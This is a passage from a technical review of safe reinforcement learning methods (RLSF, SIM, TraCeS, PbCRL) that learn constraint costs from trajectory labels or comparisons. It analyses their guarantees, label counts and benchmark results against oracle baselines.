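In their conference slides, Chirra and colleagues assume that each safe state receives a safe label at least once. The threshold of $\tfrac12$ requires more than that, since our state had two safe labels and was still classified as unsafe. With perfect labels, one safe segment proves that all its steps are safe, so a learner with exact counts could treat any state it had seen in a safe segment as safe. A neural network only has estimates, and if it treated every state with an estimate above zero as safe, small errors would make it miss unsafe states.

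Overestimates of cost can also persist, because the policy avoids states that seem costly and so never collects the labels that would show them to be harmless. If the model underestimates the cost of a state, the policy goes there and the new labels correct the error. When Chirra and colleagues cut the buffer to 100,000 steps, about two rounds of data, policies became too conservative. They suggest that this happened partly because overestimates persisted and partly because the model forgot where the unsafe regions were once it lost its old labels.

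The paper also proposes a heuristic correction to the budget, $\delta$, to offset the overestimate, but it needs tuning. The ideal value is the difference between the learned and the true cost, which a user without access to the true cost does not know. If the learned cost counts eight steps too many and the budget is 25, a policy that uses the whole budget has a true cost of 17. Raising the budget by 8 allows a true cost of 25, but raising it by 12 allows 29, which exceeds the original budget. Tuning $\delta$ against the simulator's cost would mean selecting on the true cost. A user could instead ask for one-step labels on a sample of trajectories and estimate $\delta$ from those.

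### What the guarantee needs

Because the learned cost never falls below the true cost, any policy that is safe under the learned cost is also safe under the true cost:

$$J_c(\pi)\le J_{c_*}(\pi)\le d .$$

This holds only if the labels contain no errors, which is true of a script that copies the true cost but may not be true of a person. Suppose an unsafe state occurs in five segments and an inattentive labeller marks three of them as safe. The estimate is then 0.6, so the learned cost is 0 and the agent can visit the state freely. The threshold still gives the right cost if the labeller misses the danger in only a minority of the segments containing a state, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

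The labelled data must also cover every pair of state and action, because the estimate for a pair that never occurs is zero divided by zero. No finite set of trajectories covers the continuous states of a simulated robot. The network fills the gaps by generalising from similar states, and it can err in either direction when it does. The proof therefore applies to an ideal table of counts, and for the trained network it is only a reason to expect errors to lean towards caution.

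RLSF also needs to know the budget. Chirra and colleagues consider this realistic because limits on acceptable cost or risk are often fixed in advance. The assumption is reasonable for a budget of zero, since a user only has to say that the robot must never be unsafe. But the budget in the Goal tasks is 40 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, and a user who can't define unsafe behaviour would struggle to choose that number. If the learned cost overcounts unsafe steps, a budget of 40 also allows fewer than 40 of them, and the user can't tell how many fewer.

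Finally, the guarantee covers only policies that meet the budget, so it can hold and still be useless. If the learned cost is 1 everywhere, for example, no policy that runs for a full episode meets a budget of 40.

### How weak the feedback was

The labeller gave one label per episode in seven tasks: Point Circle, Car Circle, Biased Pendulum, Blocked Swimmer and the velocity tasks for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. In the Goal and Push tasks and in three driving scenarios, the segments were one step long. The table shows the resulting number of labels in an average run.

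| Task | Trajectories labelled | Steps per trajectory | Steps per label | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 647 |
| Point Circle | 890 | 500 | 500 | 890 |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,170 |
| Driving, blocked road | 6,242 | 100 | 1 | 624,000 |
| Car Push | 3,368 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.4 million |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 1 | 7.9 million |

A label for a single step is the true cost of that step, because the cost is either 0 or 1. In Point Goal, the script therefore gave the learner the true cost of every step in about 7,892 trajectories. A run produces on the order of 10,000 trajectories, so this was a substantial share of the run. At one label per second, a person would need 274 eight-hour days to provide the same labels. Holding down a button while watching a recording would be quicker, but the person's reaction time would make the labels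 inaccurate for contacts that last only a few steps.

Chirra and colleagues give two reasons for using such short segments. The first is that in the Goal and Push tasks the robot touches small obstacles very briefly, so a label for a long segment gives little information about where the danger was. They tested this by comparing one-step labels with whole-episode labels in Point Circle and Point Goal. In Point Goal, whole-episode labels led to a considerably larger overestimate and significantly worse performance. The second reason is that an untrained policy was so unsafe in the driving scenarios that almost every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the model almost no safe segments to learn from.

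The positive budget in the Goal tasks probably made the problem worse. A policy that uses a budget of 40 is likely to have at least one unsafe step in most episodes, so the labeller marks most episodes as unsafe even when the policy satisfies the constraint. If 90 per cent of episodes are labelled unsafe, a harmless state that appears in every episode gets an estimate of about 0.1 and a learned cost of 1. Better training does not help much here, whereas with a budget of zero the share of unsafe labels falls as the policy improves.

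In all seven tasks with whole-episode labels, the true cost is also a single threshold on position or speed, which an engineer could write in one line. The driving scenarios, where the cost combines speed, position and distance to other cars, are closer to the problem that motivated the method, but there RLSF had a label for every step. In their abstract, Chirra and colleagues attribute near-optimal performance to "relying solely on trajectory-level feedback across multiple domains". That is a fair description of the threshold tasks, but a reader could easily take it to include the driving. There is an acknowledgment in the limitations section and the slides that some environments needed feedback on single states.

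*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* had already assumed a labeller that judges individual state-action pairs, and presented an algorithm called SABRE for that setting. Chirra and colleagues criticise earlier work for depending on such labels because they are expensive to collect from people, but RLSF also depends on them when it uses one-step segments. These segments remove the overestimate in theory, leaving a test of whether a classifier can learn a binary cost from exact examples and apply it to unlabelled trajectories.

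### SIM, trained on flagged trajectories

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham had earlier tested an agent on weaker feedback than this in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023). Their method, SIM, starts from an existing policy and sorts trajectories into two sets, without learning a cost function. Good trajectories have a high return and a cost within the budget, while bad ones have a low return or a cost over the budget. A classifier learns to tell the steps of bad trajectories from those of good ones and of the current policy, and training moves the policy away from the bad set.

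In most of their experiments, Hoang and colleagues use the true cost to sort the trajectories. In one additional test, they assume that the cost function is unavailable and that a labeller flags each trajectory whose total cost exceeds the budget. SIM doesn't need to know the budget in that test, because the labeller has already applied it.

The proof behind the test starts with the initial policy, removes every flagged trajectory and rescales the probabilities of the others. No remaining trajectory exceeds the budget, so their average cost cannot exceed it either. But an agent can only choose actions, and where chance affects the outcome, the same actions may lead to both flagged and unflagged trajectories, so the policy in the proof may not exist. Requiring every trajectory to stay within the budget is also stricter than limiting the average cost.

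Hoang and colleagues ran the test on two tasks, Point Goal and Car Push. They started from a policy trained by unconstrained PPO, instead of PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost as in their other experiments, so the cost did not influence the starting policy. They compared SIM with PPO and with a PPO-Lagrangian agent that still had the true cost, and report that SIM produced safe policies with competitive rewards. They show only learning curves for these two tasks, so the demonstration is useful but narrow.

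### Results against the oracle baselines

Chirra and colleagues compare RLSF with four other agents on 11 benchmark tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and one version of SIM, which train on the true cost, are the oracle baselines. A second version of SIM learns from flagged trajectories, and so does Safe Distribution Matching (SDM), a variant that keeps the safety labels separate from the reward. The table gives the returns on the four obstacle tasks, with the true cost in brackets.

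| Task | Budget | PPO-Lagrangian, best seed | SIM with the true cost, best seed | RLSF, mean of six seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 40 | 26.16 (34.19) | 26.10 (31.83) | 24.65 (35.08) |
| Car Goal | 40 | 27.37 (41.67) | 26.44 (35.41) | 24.28 (41.25) |
| Point Push | 35 | 6.00 (26.08) | 10.84 (26.96) | 2.68 (30.51) |
| Car Push | 35 | 3.07 (20.53) | 2.68 (20.95) | 1.54 (27.69) |

RLSF stays within the budget on three of these tasks and slightly exceeds it on Car Goal, as does the best run of PPO-Lagrangian. Chirra and colleagues state that RLSF reaches about 80 per cent of the performance of PPO-Lagrangian's best run in 7 of the 11 tasks. Its return is above that level in the two Goal tasks, at 94 and 89 per cent, but only 45 and 50 per cent in the Push tasks. For the total to be seven, RLSF must have reached that level in five of the seven tasks with whole-episode labels. Those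 five are the real support for the claim about weak feedback, since in the two Goal tasks the agent learned from the true cost of single steps.

The percentages also depend on the choice of oracle. On Point Push, SIM with the true cost earns 10.84, far more than PPO-Lagrangian, and RLSF reaches only 25 per cent of that. On Point Goal, the PPO-Lagrangian baseline was strong. Its best run earned about twice as much as the agent that Ji and colleagues trained with the same algorithm. They used a lower budget, and the layouts may differ, but there is no sign here that the baseline was weakened to make RLSF look better.

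Comparing an oracle's best seed with RLSF's mean also makes RLSF look worse than it is. Chirra and colleagues explain that they treat the oracle as an upper bound, which they aim to match rather than beat. Suppose six runs of an oracle earn 18, 20, 22, 22, 24 and 26. Their mean is 22 and the best is 26, so a second method with the same six results would appear to reach only 85 per cent of the oracle's return.

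By a rough calculation, most of RLSF's apparent shortfall on the Push tasks could come from comparing its mean return with PPO-Lagrangian's best run. The standard error of RLSF's return on Point Push is 1.03, which for six seeds implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 between runs. If the returns are roughly normally distributed, the best of six should be about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, at about 5.9, compared with 6.00 for PPO-Lagrangian's best run. The same estimate for Car Push is 3.1, compared with 3.07 for PPO-Lagrangian, and on the Goal tasks it exceeds the oracle's best run. RLSF would still be unreliable on the Push tasks, because its returns varied a great deal between runs and a user who trains one agent can't expect the best of six.

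The comparison with the flag-based versions of SIM and SDM is harder to interpret. Chirra and colleagues say they gave both agents an advantage by labelling every trajectory, about 10,000 per run, while RLSF had labels for only a selection. But SIM and SDM got one label per trajectory, while RLSF got 1,000 on the Goal and Push tasks, so it had hundreds of times as many labels in total. RLSF earned more than twice as much reward as either of them on both Goal tasks. On each Push task, one of them earned at least slightly more than RLSF but exceeded the budget, so the paper's statement that RLSF did better on both reward and safety in every environment is too strong. In the tasks with whole-episode labels, SIM and SDM did get more labels than RLSF, so RLSF's lead there is better evidence for its method of assigning costs to steps.

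In the driving scenarios, RLSF's violation rate, the share of steps that were unsafe, was comparable to that of PPO-Lagrangian and far below that of unconstrained PPO. This shows that the classifier can represent a cost with several components when every step of the selected trajectories is labeled. It is still unknown whether the classifier could recover such a cost from one label per drive. Li and colleagues later reran RLSF as a baseline for PbCRL, their method based on comparisons.

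### Using the learned cost on another robot

Chirra and colleagues also tested whether the learned cost is useful for training a different agent. They trained a Point robot with RLSF on the Circle and Goal tasks, froze the learned cost, and used it to train a Doggo robot from scratch without further labels. They compared this Doggo with one trained on the true cost. Both used PPO-Lagrangian, with three seeds each.

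| Task | Measure | Trained on the true cost | Trained on the transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doggo Circle | Return | 2.69 ± 0.24 | 2.00 ± 0.27 |
| Doggo Circle | Violation rate, share of steps | 0.63% ± 0.09 | 0.18% ± 0.05 |
| Doggo Goal | Return | 1.45 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.26 |
| Doggo Goal | Cost, budget 40 | 40.86 ± 4.80 | 37.31 ± 6.77 |

The agent trained on the transferred cost earned 74 per cent of the oracle's return on Circle and 83 per cent on Goal, with fewer violations on Circle and no clear difference in cost on Goal. The Circle result is consistent with the learned cost being an overestimate, which would fit its training on whole-episode labels. Transfer is a harder test of the learned cost than the main experiments, where the labeller kept correcting the model as the policy changed, because a new robot explored the task without further corrections. However, both agents earned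 low returns, so they did not explore much of what a more capable robot could do wrong. On Goal, even the Doggo trained with the true cost earned only about an eighteenth of the Point robot's return.

To make the transfer possible, the researchers removed the robot's acceleration and velocity from the cost model's inputs and kept the sensor readings of goals, boundaries and obstacles. This works because the true cost in these two tasks depends on the robot's position. In the velocity tasks, removing velocity would have taken away the quantity that defines the cost. A user who doesn't know the cost function would have to guess which inputs are safe to remove.

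## TraCeS, trained on one label per trajectory

Low and Kumar's TraCeS (Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety) removes RLSF's requirement that the user know the budget. The learner receives neither the cost function nor the budget, only a label marking each trajectory as acceptable or not. A script computes the label from the trajectory's true total cost and a hidden budget, usually 25. Low and Kumar published the paper in 2025 and a revised version, with Ze Gong as an additional author, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

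### From a label to a score for each step

TraCeS treats violations as irreversible. Once the cost so far has passed the budget, nothing the agent does later can make the trajectory safe again, so the probability that it is still safe can only stay level or fall with each step. A neural network estimates a factor $\hat P_t$ between 0 and 1 for every step, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the whole trajectory is safe:

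$$\hat p_\tau=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat P_t .$$

If three steps have factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.45. A factor near 1 means the step made little difference, and a factor near 0 means the trajectory probably became unsafe at that step.

Chirra and colleagues had given up fitting a product of this kind because the gradients vanished or exploded. Low and Kumar fit it directly by maximum likelihood. To keep the calculation stable, they add the logarithms of the factors and keep each logarithm at or above −7, a factor of about 0.0009.

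The network is recurrent, so it carries a summary of earlier steps forward. It needs this memory because the tenth unsafe step in an episode may be harmless, while the 26th makes the whole episode unsafe. A perfect estimator could give the first 25 unsafe steps a factor of 1 and the next one a factor near 0, although the true cost counts them all equally. In the trained networks, the estimated damage tends to peak near the step where the true cost passes 25. Low and Kumar therefore describe the scores as a substitute that is useful for control, and do not claim to have recovered the hidden cost.

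The policy receives the same summary as input, so it can behave differently when the budget is nearly used up. A standard PPO-Lagrangian agent receives only the current state, which gives TraCeS one advantage over the oracle baseline.

### What the labels can identify

Suppose the true totals of two episodes are 20 and 30 and the budget is 25. If we add 10 to both totals and to the budget, the totals become 30 and 40, the budget becomes 35, and both labels stay the same. In general,

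$$\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\le b\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_t c(s_t,a_t)+k\le b+k ,$$

so no number of whole-trajectory labels can determine the cost and the budget separately. Doubling both leaves the labels unchanged as well.

Low and Kumar's own comparison method, C-T (for "cost-threshold"), learns a cost $\hat c$ and a budget $\hat b$. It estimates the probability that a trajectory is safe as $\sigma(\hat b-\sum_t\hat c)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Low and Kumar suggest that the ambiguity in the constant contributed to C-T's erratic results.

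The constant does no harm if it raises the costs and the budget equally. If every total and the budget rise by 10, the average cost also rises by 10, and the same policies stay within the budget. But the constraint that Low and Kumar write down for C-T discounts the costs and not the budget. With their discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps adds only about 1 to the discounted cost, while the budget rises by 10, so the policy gains about 9 units of slack that have no basis in the labels.

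A more serious gap is that a label does not show how far a total exceeded the budget. If a policy has a cost of 20 in 80 per cent of its episodes and 30 in the rest, its average is 22. A different cost function that assigned 100 to the unsafe episodes could produce the same labels but an average of 36. The labels can therefore be used to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable trajectories, but not to determine whether the average cost is within the budget.

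### The 90 per cent rule and the stricter rule used in training

TraCeS avoids estimating the budget by using a constraint on the labels themselves. The user chooses a number $d$, and at least that share of the policy's trajectories should be acceptable. Low and Kumar set $d$ to 0.9. Replacing the unknown labels with the network's estimates gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat p_\tau]\ge d .$$

PPO-Lagrangian needs a cost that adds up over steps, and this constraint contains a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the difference:

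$$\log \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat p_\tau]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\hat P_t\Big].$$

TraCeS requires the right-hand side to be at least $\log d$, which guarantees that the left-hand side is too. Each step has a cost of $-\log\hat P_t$ and the budget is $-\log 0.9\approx 0.105$, so PPO-Lagrangian can run as usual.

The new constraint is stricter than the 90 per cent rule. Suppose the network estimates 0.99 for 95 per cent of trajectories and 0.1 for the other 5 per cent. The average estimate is about 0.95, which satisfies the rule, but the average of the summed costs is about 0.125, which exceeds the limit of 0.105.

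The difference grows as the network becomes more confident. Suppose it gives every acceptable trajectory an estimate of 1, and every unacceptable one a single factor at the lower limit. Each unacceptable trajectory then has a cost of 7, so the budget of 0.105 allows only 1.5 per cent of trajectories to be unacceptable, instead of 10 per cent. Even setting $d$ to 0.5 would raise this limit to only about 10 per cent.

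Low and Kumar prove that the gap between the two sides of the inequality is at most $\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_\tau)/(2\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest estimate for any trajectory. In the example with estimates of 0.99 and 0.1, the bound is 1.88 and the actual gap is 0.07. With up to 1,000 factors per trajectory, $\epsilon$ can be so small that the bound is useless for estimating the gap, and they present it only as a worst case. The error is in the safe direction if the network's estimates are accurate. If the network overestimates how safe trajectories are, the policy can satisfy the constraint and still be unsafe.

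### Training on one constraint and scoring on another

The final score uses the usual CMDP constraint, which limits the average true cost to 25. A policy can meet this constraint and fail the 90 per cent rule, or the reverse, as the following two invented policies show.

| Policy | Acceptable episodes | At least 90 per cent acceptable? | Average cost | Average within 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of episodes cost 0, 5% cost 600 | 95% | Yes | 30 | No |
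| 80% of episodes cost 20, 20% cost 30 | 80% | No | 22 | Yes |

A policy can meet one requirement and fail the other by a wide margin. A policy with a cost of 26 in 96 per cent of its episodes and 0 in the others has an average just below 25, although almost all its episodes are unacceptable. Conversely, if nine episodes in ten have a cost of 25 and the tenth has a cost of 1,000, the policy meets the 90 per cent rule with an average of 122.5.

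Under the stricter rule used in training, a confident network would reject both policies in the table, because violations in 5 per cent of episodes already cost 0.35. But a policy that costs 1,000 in 1.5 per cent of episodes and 25 in the rest would still pass, with an average of about 40. Only a requirement that every trajectory stays within the budget would guarantee that the average does too. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as a separate type of problem, in which the constraint must hold with probability 1.

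*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how limiting damage in every episode differs from limiting average damage. Each time the agent goes left, it receives one unit of reward and one of damage, and going right stops both from accumulating. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only average damage must stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but the second exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of its episodes.

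A constraint on an average can also be made strict enough to imply a constraint on a probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a cost for which limiting the expected sum ensures that the agent probably avoids unsafe states altogether. The two constraints are not equivalent, because an agent can satisfy the one on the probability without satisfying the one on the average. The logarithmic constraint in TraCeS similarly limits an average to constrain a probability.

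Like TraCeS, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which trains policies from a fixed dataset, mixes the two. It defines a trajectory as unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget, but a policy as safe if its expected cost is within the budget. The labels also come from the benchmark's own cost function, so that labelling errors don't confound the test of the algorithm.

### Most runs had more than one label per trajectory

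Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 tasks. Four are the velocity tasks for Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. In four Circle tasks, a Point or Car robot circles an area without crossing its boundaries. In the other four, which come from a separate collection called Bullet Safety Gym, a robot runs along an avenue between safety boundaries. None of the 12 is a Goal or Push task, for which RLSF had needed a label for every step.

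The main experiments used many labels per trajectory, not one. The script labelled the trajectory so far at every 20th step in the velocity and Circle tasks, and at every fifth step in the Run tasks. A velocity episode of 1,000 steps therefore had 50 labels. The paper reports that Ant needed 4,657 labelled trajectories on average, which comes to about 233,000 labels.

Once one of these labels is "unsafe", all later ones must be too, so they carry less information than their number suggests. Together they show whether the cost passed 25 and, if so, in which 20-step window. That is much more information than a single yes or no, and closer to a stop signal from someone watching the episode.

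A separate test on four tasks used 5,000 trajectories, each labelled only at the end. The numbers in brackets are average true costs, and the budget is 25.

| Task | Labels along the trajectory | One label at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,885 (19.5) | 2,519 (16.6) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,373 (22.4) | 1,530 (50.8) |
| AntRun | 590.5 (21.4) | 518.1 (26.6) |
| CarRun | 568.3 (23.3) | 511.2 (6.2) |

With one label per trajectory, returns fell on all four tasks and two policies went over the budget. The AntRun policy exceeded it only slightly, but the HalfCheetah policy's average cost was twice the budget and varied widely between runs. The evidence for the weakest form of feedback is therefore mixed, and much more limited than the 12-task comparison might suggest.

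The effect of label spacing varied by task. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, labelling every 100 steps instead of every 20 improved results on Ant. On Walker2d, it raised the average cost from 22.6 to 28.0 and cut the return by about a sixth.

### Returns and costs against the oracle baselines

For the main comparison, Low and Kumar trained each method with eight random seeds and evaluated the final policies. The five oracle baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, a variant that controls the cost weight differently, and three other constrained algorithms. The table shows average returns, with average true costs in brackets. The third column gives the highest return among the oracles whose average cost was at most 25.

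| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | Best oracle within budget | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 46.6 (21.5) | 46.6 | 41.9 (1.6) | 43.2 (16.2) |
| Point Circle 2 | 41.7 (29.1) | 41.3 | 39.9 (2.6) | 41.1 (19.8) |
| Car Circle 1 | 18.3 (23.5) | 18.3 | 14.3 (33.8) | 17.4 (11.3) |
| Car Circle 2 | 16.2 (28.3) | 14.9 | 13.7 (20.2) | 15.2 (11.9) |
| Ant | 3,313 (14.4) | 3,313 | 2,221 (5.8) | 2,885 (19.5) |
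| HalfCheetah | 3,008 (2.1) | 3,008 | 2,469 (0.5) | 2,373 (22.4) |
| Hopper | 1,046 (29.1) | 1,358 | 1,578 (20.4) | 1,611 (17.1) |
| Walker2d | 2,682 (10.3) | 2,682 | 2,798 (0.3) | 2,211 (24.1) |
| AntRun | 683.7 (25.4) | 684.8 | not tested | 590.5 (21.4) |
| BallRun | 579.5 (17.8) | 603.2 | not tested | 457.0 (24.7) |
| CarRun | 577.7 (22.0) | 577.7 | not tested | 568.3 (23.3) |
| DroneRun | 459.0 (33.2) | 449.9 | not tested | 440.0 (13.6) |

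TraCeS keeps its average cost within the budget on every task, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the budget on five. Low and Kumar describe TraCeS as "competitive with partial- and full-knowledge methods". That is fair for seven tasks, where its return is at least 90 per cent of the best oracle's. On the other five, its return is 13 to 24 per cent lower than the best oracle's, although the oracle's lead on BallRun is uncertain because its returns varied greatly between seeds.

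Caution explains only part of TraCeS's shortfall in return. On HalfCheetah, its return is about a fifth lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its cost is ten times as high. It also has a lower return and a higher cost on Ant and Walker2d. On the Circle tasks, its return is slightly lower, but so is its cost, as one would expect from a strict constraint.

Some trained policies may exceed the budget even when the average cost is within it. On Walker2d, TraCeS has a mean cost of 24.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9 between seeds. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, about three of the eight policies exceeded the budget of 25. The same caution applies to the oracles, several of which varied more between seeds.

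The main results also omit the share of acceptable trajectories, which TraCeS trained its policies to control. TraCeS reports this share only for a small experiment in which a person marked whether HalfCheetah fell within 150 steps. The agent trained on 100 labelled trajectories with no other reward. After training, 66.7 per cent of its trajectories were acceptable, compared with 50.0 per cent for RLSF and 33.3 per cent for C-T. The TraCeS result was still well short of 90 per cent, and the ranking is tentative because the experiment used only three seeds.

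RLSF achieved higher reward than TraCeS on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with almost no safety cost, and lower reward on the other six tasks. RLSF was given the budget, but the comparison may still have been unfair to it. Low and Kumar applied "the same sparse labeling strategy" to both methods. If that included the rule for assigning labels as well as their spacing, a segment containing an early unsafe step could be labelled "safe" because the total cost was still below 25. RLSF's guarantee holds only if segments labelled "safe" contain no unsafe steps.

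C-T exceeded the budget on seven of the 12 tasks, with an average cost of 284 on Hopper. It stayed within the budget on the other five, and earned more reward than TraCeS on four of those. The main advantage of TraCeS over this simpler method is therefore reliability. TraCeS also generally needed fewer labelled trajectories.

### How the hidden budget, the data and the settings affected the results

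Low and Kumar raised the script's budget from 25 to 50 and gave the learner no information about the change except through the labels. Average costs rose to between 38.9 and 49.9 on the four tasks they tested, which is good evidence that the policies responded to the new budget. Even with the larger budget, returns on Ant and AntRun were lower than in the main experiment.

The user still has to choose $d$. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, results were similar at 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.8, Hopper's average cost was 26.7, and at 0.5 the average cost was over 25 on all four tested tasks. A user can reasonably decide how often trajectories should be acceptable, but finding the value that keeps the average cost within a hidden budget would require measuring that cost. Choosing 0.9 because it keeps the average cost within budget would be selection on the true cost.

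The reported totals exclude the labels used in pretraining. Before training a policy, Low and Kumar trained the network on the DSRL collection until it classified between 89 and 97 per cent of held-out trajectories correctly. The data file for the Hopper example in their published code has a name ending in 2240, which is probably the number of trajectories. If so, pretraining could increase the 2,993 labelled trajectories reported for that task by up to three quarters. In a test without pretraining, average costs stayed within the budget on all four tasks and returns fell by between 2 and 18 per cent, so the method benefits from the collection but does not depend on it.

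The code's settings also differ from the paper's. The paper lists recurrent layers of size 4 and a learning rate of 0.001, while the code's Hopper example uses 16 and 0.0001, with a target accuracy of 94 per cent. A user without the true cost could choose settings by their accuracy on labels. If the researchers instead chose them by comparing the true costs of the resulting policies, they would have given TraCeS more information than its labels contain.

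Random errors in the labels affected some tasks more than others. Low and Kumar reversed 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the labels and report that costs stayed near or below the budget at rates up to 10 per cent. That holds for three of the four tasks, but Hopper's average cost was 33.9 at 5 per cent and 49.0 at 20 per cent. On AntRun, the cost changed little while the return fell by more than a third. Labels from a person who consistently overlooks one kind of danger would be a harder test, because collecting more of them would repeat the error.

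## PbCRL, trained on comparisons between trajectories

A safe-or-unsafe label for a whole trajectory shows whether the trajectory broke the budget, but not by how much. Comparisons seem to offer some of the missing information, since they rank trajectories by cost. Li and colleagues presented Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), which learns a cost from both comparisons and labels, at ICML in 2026. They argue that a cost model can get every comparison and label right and still underestimate the average cost, and they designed PbCRL to correct for this.

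### Learning a cost from comparisons

Each record in the training data contains two trajectories, an answer giving the one with the lower cost, and a label for each trajectory. PbCRL fits these answers with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for rewards. The sign is reversed because a lower cost is better:

$$\hat P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big).$$

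Here $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned cost of a whole trajectory and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two trajectories have the same learned cost, the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one's learned cost is 1 lower than the other's, its probability is 0.73.

Li and colleagues use the labels to locate the budget on the learned cost scale. They treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory whose true cost equals the budget and whose learned cost is zero. The probability that a trajectory is safe is then $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$, so a trajectory with a negative learned cost counts as safe. PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy under the constraint $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat C(\tau)]\le 0$. Fixing the learned budget at zero also removes the free constant that Low and Kumar suspected of making their comparison method C-T erratic.

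Safe RLHF, a method for language models, learns a cost in much the same way. Li and colleagues adapted it to robots as a baseline, which they called PPO-BT.

The comparisons and the labels can have opposite effects on a learned cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example with two texts, both labelled "safe". The first has a fixed cost of −0.9, and raters consistently judge the second more harmful. With about five texts to compare, the comparisons outweigh the label by two to one, and the second text gets a cost of about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero. Li and colleagues are concerned with underestimates, but the Bradley-Terry model can therefore overestimate costs too.

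### The same ranking with a different average

Suppose a policy produces five episodes equally often and the budget is 25. The table shows each episode's cost under two invented cost functions.

| Episode | Cost under function A | Cost under function B | Label under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Safe |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | Safe |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | Safe |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | Unsafe |
| 5 | 35 | 140 | Unsafe |
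| Average | 19 | 40 | |

All ten possible comparisons and all five labels are the same under A and B. But the policy is within the budget under A and well over it under B. If B is the true cost and the learner infers a cost like A, it will accept an unsafe policy.

Li and colleagues expect true costs in robot tasks to look more like B, because violations tend to come in clusters. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is likely to commit more violations, so a few episodes have very high costs, which gives the distribution a long right tail. They report that the Bradley-Terry model produces a roughly symmetric distribution, more like A.

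The shape of the loss helps explain why. Once two trajectories are 5 apart in learned cost, the model assigns a probability of 99.3 per cent to the correct answer, and moving them further apart can reduce the loss by at most 0.007. Training therefore does little to widen the gap between episodes 4 and 5 from 5 to 110.

The labelling script also removes information about how much two trajectories differ in cost. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters are inconsistent, and more so when the costs are close, so in principle the rate at which raters disagree shows the size of the difference. A script that always picks the lower true cost gives the same label every time, so its labels show only which trajectory has the lower cost. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a reward fitted to noiseless rankings had an arbitrary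 scale. The researchers set the scale by hand so that the average preference probability was 0.9.

### The dead zone

PbCRL's main correction is to ask for more than a positive cost from unsafe trajectories. The ordinary loss for an unsafe trajectory is $-\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau))$, and PbCRL replaces it with

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big),$$

where $\delta>0$ is the width of a "dead zone" above the budget. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to the budget correction in RLSF.) Take an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 0.5. The ordinary loss pushes this cost up with a force of 0.38, and a dead zone of 1 increases the force to 0.62. The loss for safe trajectories stays the same, so the unsafe ones move away from the threshold and the average rises.

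Li and colleagues prove that each unsafe trajectory gets a higher learned cost than it would without the dead zone. The proof assumes that each trajectory's cost is adjusted independently, using only that trajectory's label. Under the same assumptions, one can show that the increase is at most $\delta$, because training with the dead zone is equivalent to starting ordinary training $\delta$ lower and adding $\delta$ back at the end. This limit is the same for mildly unsafe and disastrous trajectories. Li and colleagues call the result a heavier right tail, meaning that learned costs are more likely to exceed any given positive value. Raising the cost of every unsafe trajectory by the same amount would also have this effect, but it would not reproduce the long tail of function B. A neural network that also has to fit the comparisons may behave differently, so the case for a realistic tail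 depends on the experiments.

The example above also shows why the right width is hard to find. With the budget set at zero, the costs under A are −20, −15, −10, 5 and 10, with an average of −6. If the dead zone raises the two unsafe costs by 15 each, the average becomes zero, and any larger increase makes the learner reject the policy. The learner should reject it if B is the true cost but accept it if A is. The comparisons and labels are the same in both cases, so they cannot show how wide the dead zone should be.

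PbCRL starts with a fixed width and adjusts it while the policy trains, trying to match the share of trajectories that the cost model predicts to be unsafe to the share that the labeller marks as unsafe. This helps put the boundary in the right place, but it does not correct the average, because the share is 40 per cent under both A and B. The formula for the predicted share also does not contain $\delta$ and so gives no direct gradient for updating it, which means that anyone reimplementing this step will have to work out how to do the update.

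### The variance term

A cost model that assigns nearly the same cost to every trajectory gives the policy little to learn from, even if the order is correct. PbCRL therefore adds a term that rewards variation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SNR}}=-\zeta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat C(\tau)\big)}{H},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the comparison answers in a batch and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the term. SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. If the pairs are in random order, the first trajectory wins about half the time and $H$ stays near 0.69, so in practice the term mostly rewards variance.

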